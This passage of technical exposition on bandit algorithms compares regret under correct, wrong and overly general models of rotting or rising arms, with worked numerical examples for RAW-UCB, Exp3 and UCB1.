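For rotting arms, a correct model improves the order of regret from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$. In the example of the advertisement that wears out, the regret bound is about 6,700 for restarted Exp3.P and about 1,800 for RAW-UCB. The gain is larger for rising arms, because adversarial bounds on static and dynamic regret are computed from the rewards each arm would give after the learner's own past pulls. In a two-armed example by Heidari and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives $n/T$ on its $n$-th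 pull. Always pulling the constant arm gives zero static regret, but over 20,000 rounds it earns 2,000, while always pulling the other arm earns about 10,000. Heidari and colleagues add that the example is easy to adapt so that Exp3 fails too.

A wrong model of how rewards depend on past choices can also cause large regret. RAW-UCB assumes that an arm it has abandoned never improves, and it is deterministic, so an adversary can predict its pulls. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and the adversary sets arm 2's reward to 0.1 in the rounds when RAW-UCB pulls it and 0.9 in all others. RAW-UCB pulls arm 2 about 106 times in 20,000 rounds and has a static regret of about 8,000. Over the same number of rounds, Exp3 has an expected static regret of at most about 235 for any table of rewards fixed in advance.

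Using a model that is too general also loses reward. On two arms with fixed means of 0.9 and 0.5, Amichay and Mansour's algorithm pulls the worse arm about 4,200 times to estimate a slope of zero, and loses about 1,700 in reward, compared with about 42 for UCB1.

The learner can detect some violations of the rotting model. If rewards increase on an arm it is still pulling, it can see the increase in its data, but it can detect an increase on an abandoned arm only by making forced pulls.
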